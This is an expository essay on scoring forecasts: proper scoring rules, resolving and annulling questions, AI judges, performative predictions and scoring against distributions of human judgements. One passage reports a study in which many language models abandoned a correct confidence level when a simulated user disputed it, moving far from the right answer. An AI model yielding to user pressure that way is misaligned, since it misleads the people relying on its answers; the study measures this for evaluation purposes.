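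They found nine earlier studies that had scored football forecasts, all with rules that ignored this order. To show why this was a problem, they made up five matches, each with a result and two competing forecasts, and said which forecast should win. None of the earlier rules gave the better score to the chosen forecast in all five matches, but the RPS did.

They admitted that the fifth match was the most controversial. In the published version, the home team wins, and the forecasts and their penalties are these:

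| | Forecast α | Forecast β |
|---|---|---|
| Home win, draw, away win | 0.57, 0.33, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Logarithmic | 0.562 | 0.511 |
| Brier | 0.304 | 0.240 |
| RPS | 0.195 | 0.200 |

Forecast β gave the home win a higher probability, and it has the better logarithmic and Brier scores. Forecast α has the better RPS because it put more of the remaining probability on a draw. Constantinou and Fenton defended the RPS ranking with the example of a gambler who bets that the home team won't lose. Forecast α gave that bet a 90% chance of winning, and β gave it only 80%.

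Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, objects to the whole method because one result can't show which forecast was better. In one of the five matches, the first forecast treats a home win as certain, while the second gives a home win a probability of 0.9 and a draw 0.1. The home team wins, and Constantinou and Fenton say that the first forecast was better. But if the true chances were 0.9 and 0.1, the second forecast was exactly right, and the first gave no chance to a draw, which would eventually happen if such matches were repeated.

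Wheatcroft says that a gambler who wants to bet on the home team not losing should score forecasts of that event separately. He also shows that the fifth verdict is easily reversed. If α had given the draw 0.30 and the away win 0.13, β would have had the better RPS. α keeps its advantage under the RPS even if the home team was certain to win, so it benefits from the probability it gave to a draw that couldn't have happened.

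These objections show that the five matches aren't good evidence, because the better forecast in each is chosen after the result is fixed. They don't show that the RPS is a bad score. It is strictly proper, so no forecast can score better than the true probabilities over a long run of matches.

### Simulated contests between scores

Wheatcroft then asked which score identifies the better forecaster from the fewest matches. In his first experiment, he simulated runs of matches for each of the five pairs of forecasts. For every match, the computer picked one forecast from the pair at random and drew a result from its probabilities. A "perfect" forecaster always reported the forecast that had produced the result, and an "imperfect" one always reported the other. Wheatcroft counted how often each score gave the perfect forecaster the better average.

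On the fifth pair, the logarithmic score did best for almost every run length, and the Brier score and the RPS differed little. On the fourth pair, the logarithmic and Brier scores did about equally well, while the RPS did clearly worse and improved less with longer runs of matches. The RPS showed no overall advantage on any of the five pairs.

The second experiment used bookmakers' odds from the top five English leagues, converted into probabilities with the margin removed. Wheatcroft gives the total as 39,343 matches, although his counts for each league add up to 32,820. For each simulated match, he took one match's probabilities as the truth, drew a result from them, and used another match's probabilities as an imperfect rival forecast. The rival forecast's three probabilities had to differ from the true ones by less than a set limit on average, and he tried limits of 0.01, 0.025, 0.05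 and 0.1.

With the two tightest limits, the logarithmic score identified the perfect forecaster most often, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. With the looser limits, there was generally no clear difference between the Brier score and the RPS, but the logarithmic score still tended to do significantly better than both. Wheatcroft (2021) kept this conclusion in the version published in the *Journal of Quantitative Analysis in Sports*.

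The RPS does worse than the logarithmic score on the fourth pair of forecasts, (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) and (0.60, 0.15, 0.25). Both give a home win the same probability, so a home win is no evidence for either, and the logarithmic score penalises them equally when one occurs. Under the RPS, every home win puts the forecast with the higher draw probability ahead by 0.04. Home wins are 60% of the results, and they add only noise to the RPS comparison. By a rough calculation, the RPS needs about 60% more matches than the logarithmic score to pick the perfect forecaster equally reliably.

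The logarithmic score was almost certain to do best in Wheatcroft's experiments, because choosing the forecaster with the lower logarithmic total means choosing the one who gave the whole run of results the higher probability. If one of two forecasters is exactly right, and either is equally likely to be, no other method picks the right one more often. The experiments usefully measure how much worse the alternatives do, but only in cases where somebody has the true probabilities.

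He accepts that no real forecaster does, and leaves the question of which imperfect forecasts each score favours mostly to future work. That question is the one that matters for panel ratings. Two forecasters might both give the panel's actual rating a probability of 0.05 every time, with one putting the other 0.95 on the rating just below it and the other putting it three grades away. Their logarithmic penalties are both 3.00, while their RPS penalties are 0.90 and 2.71. A defender of locality can reply that near misses are eventually rewarded, when the panel chooses the neighbouring rating. But a forecaster who is always one grade too lenient never gets that reward, even though she is far more useful than one who is always three grades off.

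The logarithmic score is therefore better for finding out which of a few candidates has the probabilities right. The case for the RPS is stronger when every candidate is somewhat wrong and larger errors do more damage, provided the organiser is willing to defend the spacing of the grades.

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) uses the RPS to score 19 language models. The models had to state which of four confidence levels, from low to very high, US climate assessments gave each of 770 claims. The researchers chose the RPS because the Brier and logarithmic scores treat all mistakes as equally wrong. When a simulated user disputed the right level, many models changed their answer, and the RPS showed that they tended to move far from it instead of to the next level. This is partly because the user always argued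 for the level at the far end of the scale.

### Answers that don't form a line

In some sets of answers, some answers are closer to each other than to the rest, even though the set has no single order. A panel might choose between "wrong because it deceives", "wrong because it will backfire", "permissible" and "required". The two kinds of "wrong" are close to each other, and so are the two kinds of "not wrong".

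We can draw this as a tree, with a trunk that splits into "wrong" and "not wrong" and two answers at the end of each branch. Two answers are two links apart if they are on the same branch and four if they are on different branches. Suppose the panel answers "wrong because it deceives". A forecaster who split her probability equally between the two kinds of "wrong" gets 0.5 from the formula E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, with distance measured in links. A forecaster who split it equally between "wrong because it deceives" and "required" gets 1. The Brier penalty is 0.5 for both forecasters.

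This score is strictly proper for the same reason as the RPS. Cutting any link divides the answers into two groups, and the score is the sum, over all links, of the Brier penalty for predicting which group contains the right answer.

If the drawing has loops, counting links can reward someone for reporting answers she knows to be false. Suppose there are five answers, A to E, where A and B are each linked to C, D and E and there are no other links. Someone who is sure that the answer is A or B, with equal chances, expects a penalty of 0.50 if she says so, but only 0.33 if she spreads her probability equally over C, D and E.

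Hilfiker and colleagues avoid this by treating each link as an electrical resistor and using the resistance between two answers as their distance. The resistance falls as the number of routes between the answers grows. In the example, the honest report then receives a penalty of 0.17 and the false report 0.33. They prove that the resulting "Resistance score" is strictly proper whenever some route connects each pair of answers. For answers in a line, it is the RPS. If every answer is linked directly to every other, so that no pair is closer than any other, it is the Brier score divided by the number of answers.

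Scores that use logarithms instead of squared errors can give credit for near misses. Hilfiker and colleagues also prove that a family of such scores on trees is strictly proper. These scores apply logarithms at each level of the tree, so a forecaster gets some credit for the right branch even if she chose the wrong answer on it.

The organiser still has to decide which answers to link. If a five-point moral scale has a sixth box for "it depends", linking that box only to 3 treats it as a neutral verdict. Linking it to all five ratings makes it equally near to "clearly permissible" and "clearly wrong". It also gives those two a shorter route to each other, which brings them closer together. When there are very many answers with many links between them, resistance depends mainly on how many links each answer has, and Hilfiker and colleagues leave open how much of the wider structure their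 score still reflects.

### What a single number reveals

Many surveys and contests ask for one number instead of a distribution. What an honest person should answer then depends on the penalty.

Under squared error, she should give her mean, for the same reason that an honest report minimises the Brier score.

Under absolute error, she should give her median, the point with half of her probability on either side. Raising her answer from k to k + 1 increases her error by one grade if the outcome is k or lower and reduces it by one grade otherwise. Each increase therefore lowers her expected error until at least half of her probability is at or below her answer.

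Someone who is paid only for an exact hit should give her mode, the rating she thinks most likely, because that gives her the best chance of being paid.

Our forecaster's mean is 3.5, and her median and mode are both 4. The three can be much further apart. Someone who assigns probabilities (0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.3) to the ratings 1 to 5 has a mode of 1, a median of 2 and a mean of 2.7. If a survey asks her what rating she expects without saying how it will score the answer, she could honestly give any of the three.

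Variance is the standard example of a feature of a belief that no score for a single reported number can elicit. Suppose a score did make it best for people to report the variance of their beliefs. Someone certain that the rating is 1 would report 0, as would someone certain that it is 5. If a third person gives each of those ratings a probability of one half, her expected penalty for any answer is the average of the other two people's expected penalties for that answer. Both of them do best by reporting 0, so she does too, even though the variance of her belief is 4.

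An organiser can avoid this problem by asking for two numbers, the mean rating and the mean of the squared rating, and scoring each with squared error. The variance is the second number minus the square of the first, which for our forecaster is 13.7 − 12.25 = 1.45. With a panel, the organiser can instead ask for a forecast of half the squared difference between the ratings of two members picked at random, and score it with squared error. The average of this quantity is the variance of the ratings within the panel. A forecaster who thinks the members will either all say 1 or all say 5 should answer 0, and one who expects half of a large panel to say 1 and half to say 5 should answer 4.

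A mean can hide disagreement within a panel. If every member gives a lie a 3, the mean is 3, but it is also 3 if half call the lie clearly permissible and half call it clearly wrong. Under squared error, the best single answer is 3 for both panels, although nobody on the divided panel holds that view. The RPS distinguishes the panels when it scores a forecast of the full distribution of ratings against one randomly chosen member's rating. On the divided panel, a forecaster who is certain of a 3 has an expected penalty of 2, compared with 1 for a forecaster who reports the split.

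A range of plausible answers can also hide a split. Haas and colleagues give the example of doctors judging how long patients with advanced melanoma will live. One group says less than a year, and another, impressed by immunotherapy, says well over five years. Haas and colleagues argue that a set of plausible answers should include everything in between. This makes sense if the ground truth is how long a patient lives, since she may well die in her third year. But if it is what doctors think, the gap between the two groups is the main thing a forecaster should report, and a single range leaves it out.

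## The view that a question should be ruled on before it is scored

In the melanoma example, an organiser could score the doctors against how long the patient lives or against what most doctors would say. On the first of the four views, she chooses between these before anyone makes a forecast, writes down what will count as the answer, and names the person or panel who will rule on it. After the ruling, she grades every report with the Brier score or another strictly proper score, as she would grade forecasts of rain.

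A proper score rewards honest forecasts of whatever the organiser records, so a ruling works as well as a measurement, even on a question that people will never agree about. Ruling before scoring works with a single forecaster and needs no assumptions about what other people believe. It also stops the organiser from choosing between two readings of a question after seeing who would win under each.

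Careful rulings take time, but a judge who can rule on only 10 claims can still give forecasters a reason to report honestly on 100. The organiser collects forecasts on all 100, then draws 10 at random for the judge to rule on and scores only those. Every report's expected penalty is a tenth of what it would be if all 100 were scored, so the same report is still best. To keep the stakes the same, she multiplies the payments by ten.

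Rules that bind the judge also seem to make rulings more repeatable. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) replayed 378 moves from nine games of a crisis exercise in which a judge and a 20-sided die decide whether each move succeeds. AI judges ruled on each move twice, with the same die rolls. When the judge could only adjust a number set by a rulebook, the second run changed 2.9% of outcomes for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 6.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the judge chose the number itself, the second run changed 15.9% and 13.5%. Epstein, who runs a wargaming consultancy, used only one scenario and no human judges, and he can't say which rulings were right.

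### Resolution, annulment and half-answers

Forecasting platforms call the ruling a resolution. A well-written question specifies the source that will settle it, the date and the form of the answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The source was the parliament's announcement, and the answer had to be a full name as given there.

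Some questions still turn out to have no clear answer. Metaculus annuls them, so nobody gets a score. Manifold, a play-money market, lets a question's author resolve it to a percentage, so each side collects part of the payout. Other organisers treat anything short of a clear Yes as a No.

This choice changes what an honest forecaster should report. Suppose she assigns probability 0.5 to a clear Yes, 0.2 to a clear No and 0.3 to an unclear outcome.

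If a muddled question is annulled, it can't affect her score, so she should report the chance of Yes among the questions that count, which is 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71.

If a muddle resolves halfway, she receives half the penalty for Yes and half the penalty for No. Her best report is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65.

If a muddle resolves No, she should report 0.50. Readers who don't know the rule can't tell what her number means.

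Annulling a question preserves the incentive to report honestly only if the decision doesn't depend on the respondent's report or score. A respondent who could get a question annulled whenever she scored badly would do best by always claiming to be certain.

The timing of a resolution can also distort reports. Suppose a question is scheduled to stay open for two years, and the event has an even chance of happening at the end of the first year and can't happen later. A platform might average a forecaster's scores over the days the question was open. Her first-year forecast then makes up the whole average if the event happens, because the question closes early, but only half of it if the event doesn't happen. This gives a yes twice the weight of a no, so her best first-year report is two thirds, although she believes one half. Metaculus avoids this by always averaging over the full scheduled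 period, with scores of zero after an early resolution.

### The market on Zelensky's suit

Platforms also need a procedure for disputes. Metaculus staff can change a resolution after users object. On Polymarket, where people trade shares that pay $1 if the prediction is right, anyone can propose a resolution by putting down a deposit. If other users keep disputing it, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the answer. Their votes count in proportion to the tokens they have staked, and those who vote against the majority lose a little of their stake.

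In 2025, Polymarket users traded more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. The rules required a photograph or video of him in one, and the answer was to be based on a consensus of credible news reports. On 24 June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. Users disputed proposals to resolve the market Yes, and in July the token holders ruled No, so people who held Yes shares got nothing.

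The criteria had fixed a deadline and a kind of evidence, but they hadn't defined "suit". Relying on news reports didn't settle the question, because people then argued about which reports counted. The token holders could also bet on the market they were judging, which a court wouldn't allow. A trader who was sure that the outfit was a suit still had to predict how the token holders would vote.

### How often written criteria fail

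Most of the recent measurements come from researchers who use AI systems to write forecasting questions in bulk. Chandak and colleagues had one language model draft about 745,000 questions with answers from about 248,000 news articles, and had another model check them. The second model rejected 60%, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the question, so specifying a source and a date evidently isn't enough to ensure a clear answer.

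Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested what is left after much stricter filtering. Their AI agents drafted 14,073 questions about the last months of 2025. Other agents then rated the questions for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could look up the answer. Only 1,499 remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates. In January 2026, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 ruled when they disagreed.

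An expert then resolved 100 of the questions by hand. She would have annulled three. In two cases the source named in the question didn't publish the figures needed to resolve it, and in the third a US government shutdown had stopped the data from being collected. The automated system made four mistakes on the 100. It gave one false Yes and one false No, and it answered two questions that it should have annulled.

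From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, which they compare favourably with about 8% on Metaculus. But their 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, and their questions all closed within about three months, while some on Metaculus stay open for years. Bosse and colleagues also built the system they were testing.

The AI judges' tendency not to annul questions is more worrying than their error rate. Across all 1,499 questions, the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. They tended to accept search results without checking whether the question allowed that source. They also did badly when a No answer required proof that something obscure hadn't happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations with ties to Venezuela to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got this wrong because they relied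 on a lack of search results and didn't check the list.

### A forecast of the ruling

Even perfect criteria don't make the ruling identical to the fact. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that a claim is true, and a judge will rule on it. Whether the claim is true or false, the judge gets it wrong 20% of the time. The judge can rule Yes in two ways, correctly on a true claim or mistakenly on a false one. The chance of a Yes is

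0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

Under any strictly proper score, she does best to report 0.62. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.2356 if she reports 0.62 and 0.2420 if she reports her belief in the claim. She isn't being dishonest if everyone understands that the question is about the ruling. But someone who reads 0.62 as the chance that the claim is true will underestimate her confidence.

With this judge, every sensible report lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A forecaster who is certain that the claim is true should say 0.8. Readers who know the error rate can recover the belief behind a report of 0.62 by calculating (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.7. An organiser who knows it can build the correction into the score, a method that belongs to the fourth view. Without the error rate, nobody can distinguish a forecaster who believes 0.7 and allows for the judge's errors from one who believes 0.62 and trusts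 the judge completely. For a moral claim, it isn't clear what an error rate would measure.

A judge's rare mistakes matter most to forecasters who are nearly certain, particularly under the logarithmic score. Suppose the judge gets 2% of answers wrong, about the rate of false Yes and No rulings in the hand-checked sample. A forecaster who knows that a claim is true expects a logarithmic penalty of 0.098 if she reports 0.98, and 0.139 if she reports 0.999. The expected Brier penalties for the two reports differ by only 0.0004.

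### Forecasts of a slower judgement

An organiser can bring rulings closer to the facts by giving the judge more time. She has to rule on only a random sample of the questions, so she can spend hours on each and let forecasters predict her rulings on the rest.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, set out to train computers to predict people's careful judgements. Because a careful judgement may take hours and a snap judgement takes seconds, they hoped to use many quick answers and a few slow ones to predict the slow answers they hadn't collected. The report came out of *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project by the research organisation Ought and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

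More than 800 volunteers gave about 25,000 probability judgements on two kinds of claim. Some claims needed a rough calculation, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. For these, the volunteers had 15 seconds to answer, another 60 to revise their answer and 180 more to revise it again. Other claims came from American politicians. For these, the volunteers had 30, 90 and 360 seconds and could do research online. The researchers asked them to minimise their squared error against the true answer or the verdict of professional fact-checkers.

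The volunteers often started at 50% and moved towards 0 or 1 as they thought. The slow answers were significantly more accurate, but by less than the researchers had expected. Differences between people were also hard to tell from noise, so the computers could learn little about how a given person would judge. Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were unlikely to be a good test of the idea. Four minutes of mental arithmetic may be too short to count as slow thinking.

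In *Part 2 amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, Lagerros, Gooen and Goldhaber describe a trial with a slower judge and human forecasters. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books. She picked ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution and spent three minutes on a first estimate for each. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. They gave whole distributions, since her conclusion would itself be a probability, and their pay depended on how much they improved on the group's combined forecast. She had six hours to judge eight of the claims, drawn at random.

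Nineteen forecasters, most of them recruited through events and forecasting websites, produced a combined forecast with an average logarithmic penalty of about 0.5, compared with about 4 for Van Nostrand's own first estimates. Lagerros and colleagues liken the difference to giving 70% rather than 5% to something that then happens, although the comparison is only rough for distributions. A second group, recruited from a website for paid online tasks, did about as badly as her first estimates, but they had less information because they weren't told who would be judging.

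This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it comes from one judge and eight claims. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim, and Lagerros and colleagues suspect that the forecasters helped mainly by being less certain than Van Nostrand had been. Asking the nineteen forecasters cost an estimated 20% more per question than asking her directly. The method would be worthwhile only with fewer forecasters or with many more claims than she could judge.

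Van Nostrand checked her consistency by spending another three hours on each of two claims and looking at the others again a week later. Her answers barely changed. That makes them a good target for forecasters to predict, but they could still be wrong.

### Several judges, one ruling

If three judges each err 20% of the time, independently of one another, their majority errs 10.4% of the time. The forecaster who believes 0.7 should then report about 0.66 instead of 0.62. Majority voting doesn't cancel mistakes that the judges share. Epstein mentions an item in a medical benchmark on which eight AI systems gave the same wrong answer. An AI auditing the answer key agreed with them rather than with the official source.

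The organiser also has to say how she will combine the judges' views, because reasonable methods can give opposite rulings. Suppose three judges consider whether a politician lied to protect a friend. The first thinks he did. The second thinks he lied for money. The third thinks he wanted to protect his friend but believed what he said. If the judges vote separately on whether he lied and whether he wanted to protect his friend, both parts pass by two votes to one, so the answer is Yes. If they vote on the whole question, two of the three say No. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox.

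Epstein met a numerical version of it with a panel of four AI judges. In his exercise, each judge sets a difficulty and a bonus, and a move succeeds if the die roll plus the bonus reaches the difficulty. On one move the judges returned these numbers:

| Judge | Difficulty | Bonus | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Second | 11 | 3 | 0.65 |
| Third | 17 | 9 | 0.65 |
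| Fourth | 12 | 6 | 0.75 |

The difficulties seem far apart, but the second and third judges agree exactly about the chance of success. Epstein first took the median of each column of raw numbers. This gives a difficulty of 13 and a bonus of 4.5, a pair that no judge chose, so the move needs a roll of at least 9. Taking the median of the implied chances instead gives 0.65, so a roll of 8 is enough.

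The two methods set different difficulties for 307 of the exercise's 378 moves, by about 2 points on average and by as much as 7. Many of these differences wouldn't change an outcome, since most rolls fall on the same side of both thresholds. Epstein prefers the implied chances because two judges can describe the same view with different pairs of numbers. His argument works for any rating with several parts.

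The judges did not disagree more on moves where the ruling was fragile, though he had also expected them to. The panel departed from the rulebook's outcome on 9.1% of the moves where the judges' views were closest and 10.5% of those where they were furthest apart. No judge used the option to say they weren't sure. The panel changed 40 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only 8 because most of the changes cancelled out. A platform that monitored only how often its questions resolved Yes could miss a similar problem.

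An organiser who would rather keep the disagreement can score forecasts against all the judges' ratings, which is where the second view starts.

### When the judge reads the forecast

The organisers removed the forecasters' probabilities and opinions, but Van Nostrand still read their sources and arguments before she ruled. Lagerros and colleagues acknowledge that reading these could have made the forecasts partly self-fulfilling. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that forecasts do not influence outcomes, and that most later work on scoring has tacitly assumed the same.

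A strictly proper score can reward a false report if the forecast influences the ruling. Suppose a panel reads a published forecast before ruling Yes or No. If the forecast is 0.7, the chance of a Yes is also 0.7, and each 10 percentage points added to the forecast raise that chance by 3.

The only honest report is 0.7, because it is the only number that is still correct after the panel has read it. It has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21. If the forecaster says 0.85 instead, the chance of a Yes rises to 0.745, and her expected penalty falls to

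0.745 × 0.15² + 0.255 × 0.85² = 0.201.

She has overstated the chance by more than 10 points and improved her expected score. Her report is less accurate, but it has made the ruling easier to predict.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that when a report can affect the outcome, no strictly proper score guarantees that an honest report scores best. For a broad class of such effects, the best-scoring report is almost never exactly honest. In their simulation of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes under the Brier score, the best-scoring report was on average 0.10 from the true probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences.

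For yes-or-no questions, an organiser who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can choose a score that keeps the error as small as she likes, but the stakes become very uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, as in a panel's five-point ratings, some error remains under every proper score, and for small amounts of influence it grows at least in proportion to the influence. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also offers a simple class of scores that discourage manipulation, but only for yes-or-no questions.

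It is easier to hide the forecasts from the panel until it has ruled. If the forecasts have to be public, many forecasters with little weight each are safer than one with a lot. Oesterheld and colleagues show that in a prediction market where no trader has much weight, the price settles close to a probability that stays correct after people see it.

More than one probability may be correct if published. In one example, a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. A forecaster scored by the Brier rule expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.09 for saying either 10% or 90%. She therefore has a reason to avoid 60%, but no reason to prefer 10%, which would probably let the bank survive, to 90%.

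## The view that the spread of people's judgements is the target

Supporters of the second view say that for moral and other subjective questions, a forecaster should predict the judgement distribution, meaning the share of a stated population that would give each possible answer. A panel ruling on the lie has to combine its members' 2s, 4s and 5s into one answer. Predicting the distribution would keep every rating, so nobody would have to decide who judged the lie correctly.

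Much of the case comes from researchers who build datasets of human-labelled text for computers to learn from. Alexandra Uma and colleagues surveyed ways of learning from disagreement in 2021. In 2022, Barbara Plank argued that variation between labels is information worth keeping, and Joris Baan, Plank and two co-authors reached the conclusion stated in the title of their paper, *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*.

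The view is attractive mainly because a survey can settle the question even when people can't settle it by arguing. People also often want to know how judgements are split. Someone deciding whether to tell the lie may care more that a fifth of her friends would never forgive it than that most of them would.

### What a majority label leaves out

In natural language inference, annotators read a passage and say whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) gives the passage "yeah i can believe that" and the statement "I agree with what you said." Two of four annotators said the statement follows, and two said it does neither.

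The majority label for an item can change when the item is annotated again. For ChaosNLI, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) took 3,113 items from two standard collections and asked 100 annotators about each. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) reports that the new majority differed from the original label on 25% of the items from one collection and 32% of those from the other. These items were selected subsets, so the percentages don't describe the collections as a whole.

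The original annotators could have been careful and still chosen the minority answer. Suppose 60% of people would say that a statement follows and 40% that it neither follows nor is contradicted. Three or more of five annotators will then choose the minority answer 32% of the time. The recorded label for such an item depends partly on luck, but the 60–40 split is stable.

The choice of target can also change which forecaster looks better. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained two versions of a language model, one on ChaosNLI's majority labels and one on the full distributions. They picked the majority answer about equally often. The version trained on majority labels had a lower error on a standard calibration check against those labels (0.036 versus 0.098), but the version trained on the full distributions was closer to the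 human shares in squared distance (0.079 versus 0.118).

The calibration check penalizes an accurate forecast of how people's judgements split. If people split 62%, 25% and 13% across the three answers, the majority label is always the first answer. A program that gives that answer a probability of 0.62 then looks underconfident, while one that gives it a probability of 1 looks perfect.

Moral verdicts come from far fewer raters. Scruples, a dataset published by Lourie, Le Bras and Choi in 2021, contains community verdicts on about 32,000 real-life anecdotes, with voters choosing among five options. In the subset that Lyu and colleagues use, the median anecdote has eight votes. If half of the community would choose a given verdict, its share among eight voters typically differs from 50% by about 18 percentage points. A forecaster who tries to predict the community's view therefore has to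 be scored against a noisy estimate of it.

### Telling disagreement from error

There would be little reason to forecast the split if people disagreed only because some of them clicked at random. Kohli tested a version of this idea with label smoothing, which moves the same fixed amount of probability from the majority label to the other answers on every item. This needs no extra annotators, and if disagreement were much the same on every item, it should work about as well as asking 100 people.

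Smoothing matched human disagreement less closely than training on real distributions did. Kohli measured the correlation, across items, between the spread of a program's probabilities and the spread of human answers. It was between 0.45 and 0.49 for five strengths of smoothing, and 0.64 for the program trained on real distributions. The conclusions held when Kohli trained on 80 annotators and tested on the other 20, so what the program had learned about disagreement also applied to people whose answers were not used in training.

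Individuals also disagree in consistent ways. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, collected about 3,000 scores from experts on some 300 product ideas. The experts' exact scores often agreed no better than chance. But a language model generally predicted an expert's other scores better when it was given that expert's past scores than when it was given past scores from several colleagues. Some of this consistency may only reflect how strictly each expert scores, because the experts' average scores differed a lot.

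These findings show that random clicking doesn't explain all of the disagreement. It could still come from mistakes that many people share, because a badly worded arithmetic problem would also split people in a predictable way, and an expert can be consistently wrong.

In VariErr, a dataset that Leonardelli and colleagues describe, four annotators labelled 500 inference items and wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels. They then judged whether each pair of label and explanation was valid. If annotators rejected their own label on a second look, it was probably a slip. Rejection by the others is harder to interpret, especially on a moral question, where "invalid" may just mean "I disagree". An organiser could remove slips without removing minority answers by letting raters withdraw only their own.

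Any rating mistakes left in the data become part of the target. Suppose everyone who reads a case gives it a 5, but 10% of raters click at random on the five-point scale. The recorded shares will be about 92% for 5 and 2% for each other rating. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who reports certainty of a 5 does only 0.008 worse in expectation than one who reports the recorded shares. Under the logarithmic score, she receives an infinite penalty the first time she is scored against a rating other than 5.

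### Scoring a forecast with a handful of raters

An organiser can't ask a whole population to rate every lie, but can ask a few people chosen at random, score the report against each person's rating with a strictly proper score, and average the penalties.

The average penalty is still strictly proper. Each rater is a random draw from the population, so each penalty has the same expected value, and so does their average. A single rater is therefore enough to make honesty optimal, and extra raters only reduce the luck in the result. A forecaster who is unsure of the shares does best to report their expected values.

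The organiser can instead turn the ratings into a histogram and measure the squared distance from the report. Let q be the population's shares, h the shares among n raters, and r the report. Each h is right on average, with a variance of q(1 − q)/n, so the expected distance is

E Σ(rₖ − hₖ)² = Σ(rₖ − qₖ)² + (1 − Σqₖ²)/n.

The last term comes from sampling and doesn't contain the report, so squared distance to a histogram is also strictly proper. On the same ratings, it ranks forecasters in the same order as the averaged Brier score, because the two differ by 1 − Σhₖ², which depends only on the ratings.

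If the true shares are (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2), a forecaster who reports these shares expects a squared distance of 0.247 with three raters, 0.148 with five and 0.007 with 100. Her average on a dataset with three raters per item therefore can't be fairly compared with someone else's on a dataset with 100. With at least two raters per item, the organiser can remove this effect by subtracting (1 − Σhₖ²)/(n − 1), where hₖ is the share of the n raters who chose grade k. If five people give the lie 2, 4, 4, 4 and 5, the forecaster's squared distance is 0.10 and the correction is 0.14. The result of −0.04 is odd for a single item, since a squared distance can't be negative, but the average over many items estimates her true squared distance from the population.

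The same reasoning applies to graded scales and logarithmic scores. The RPS, which compares cumulative probabilities, also gains a term that the forecaster can't influence. The average logarithmic penalty over the raters, which computer scientists call cross-entropy, is proper however many raters there are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the histogram to the report is also proper, because it equals the cross-entropy minus the histogram's entropy, which the forecaster can't influence.

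More raters help someone who wants to learn the shares. When Kohli trained the program on smaller groups of ChaosNLI's annotators, about 10 per item gave 87% to 95% of the improvement in Kullback–Leibler divergence that 100 gave. Learning which items people disagree about took 20 to 50 annotators per item. Kohli expects these thresholds to differ in other settings.

### Distances that reward false agreement

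Many studies use other distances between the report and the histogram. The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between the shares. The Wasserstein distance, for ordered scales, measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. None of the three is proper in general, although each is zero when the report and the histogram match.

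The fault is easiest to see with one rater, because the histogram then puts everything on a single answer. The Manhattan distance becomes twice the probability that the forecaster gave to the other answers, which is the improper linear payment written as a penalty. The Wasserstein distance becomes the forecast's average distance from the rater's answer on the scale, which is also improper. Under the Jensen–Shannon distance, a forecaster who believes that 90% of people would condemn an act expects a penalty of 0.24 if she says so, but only 0.08 if she claims that everyone would.

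Adding a few raters doesn't stop the absolute-difference penalty from favouring an exaggerated report. Suppose 90% of people condemn the act, five of them are sampled, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the reported and the sampled share. An honest report of 0.9 misses by 0.1 when the sample is unanimous, which happens 59% of the time, and also when one person dissents. Across all possible samples, its expected penalty is 0.118, while a report of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.100. Under squared difference, the honest report has the lower expected penalty, 0.018 compared with 0.028.

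Absolute difference makes it best to report the median of the shares that samples might show. If more than half of all samples contain no dissenters, the median is complete agreement. For a question with two answers, a forecaster who knows the true shares should therefore report that the minority doesn't exist whenever it falls below these sizes:

| Raters per item | Minority share below which zero is the best report |
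|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.7% |

This is a serious defect in a view meant to keep minority judgements in the record. The table also holds for the Wasserstein distance because, as *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) notes, it is equivalent to the Manhattan distance when there are two answers.

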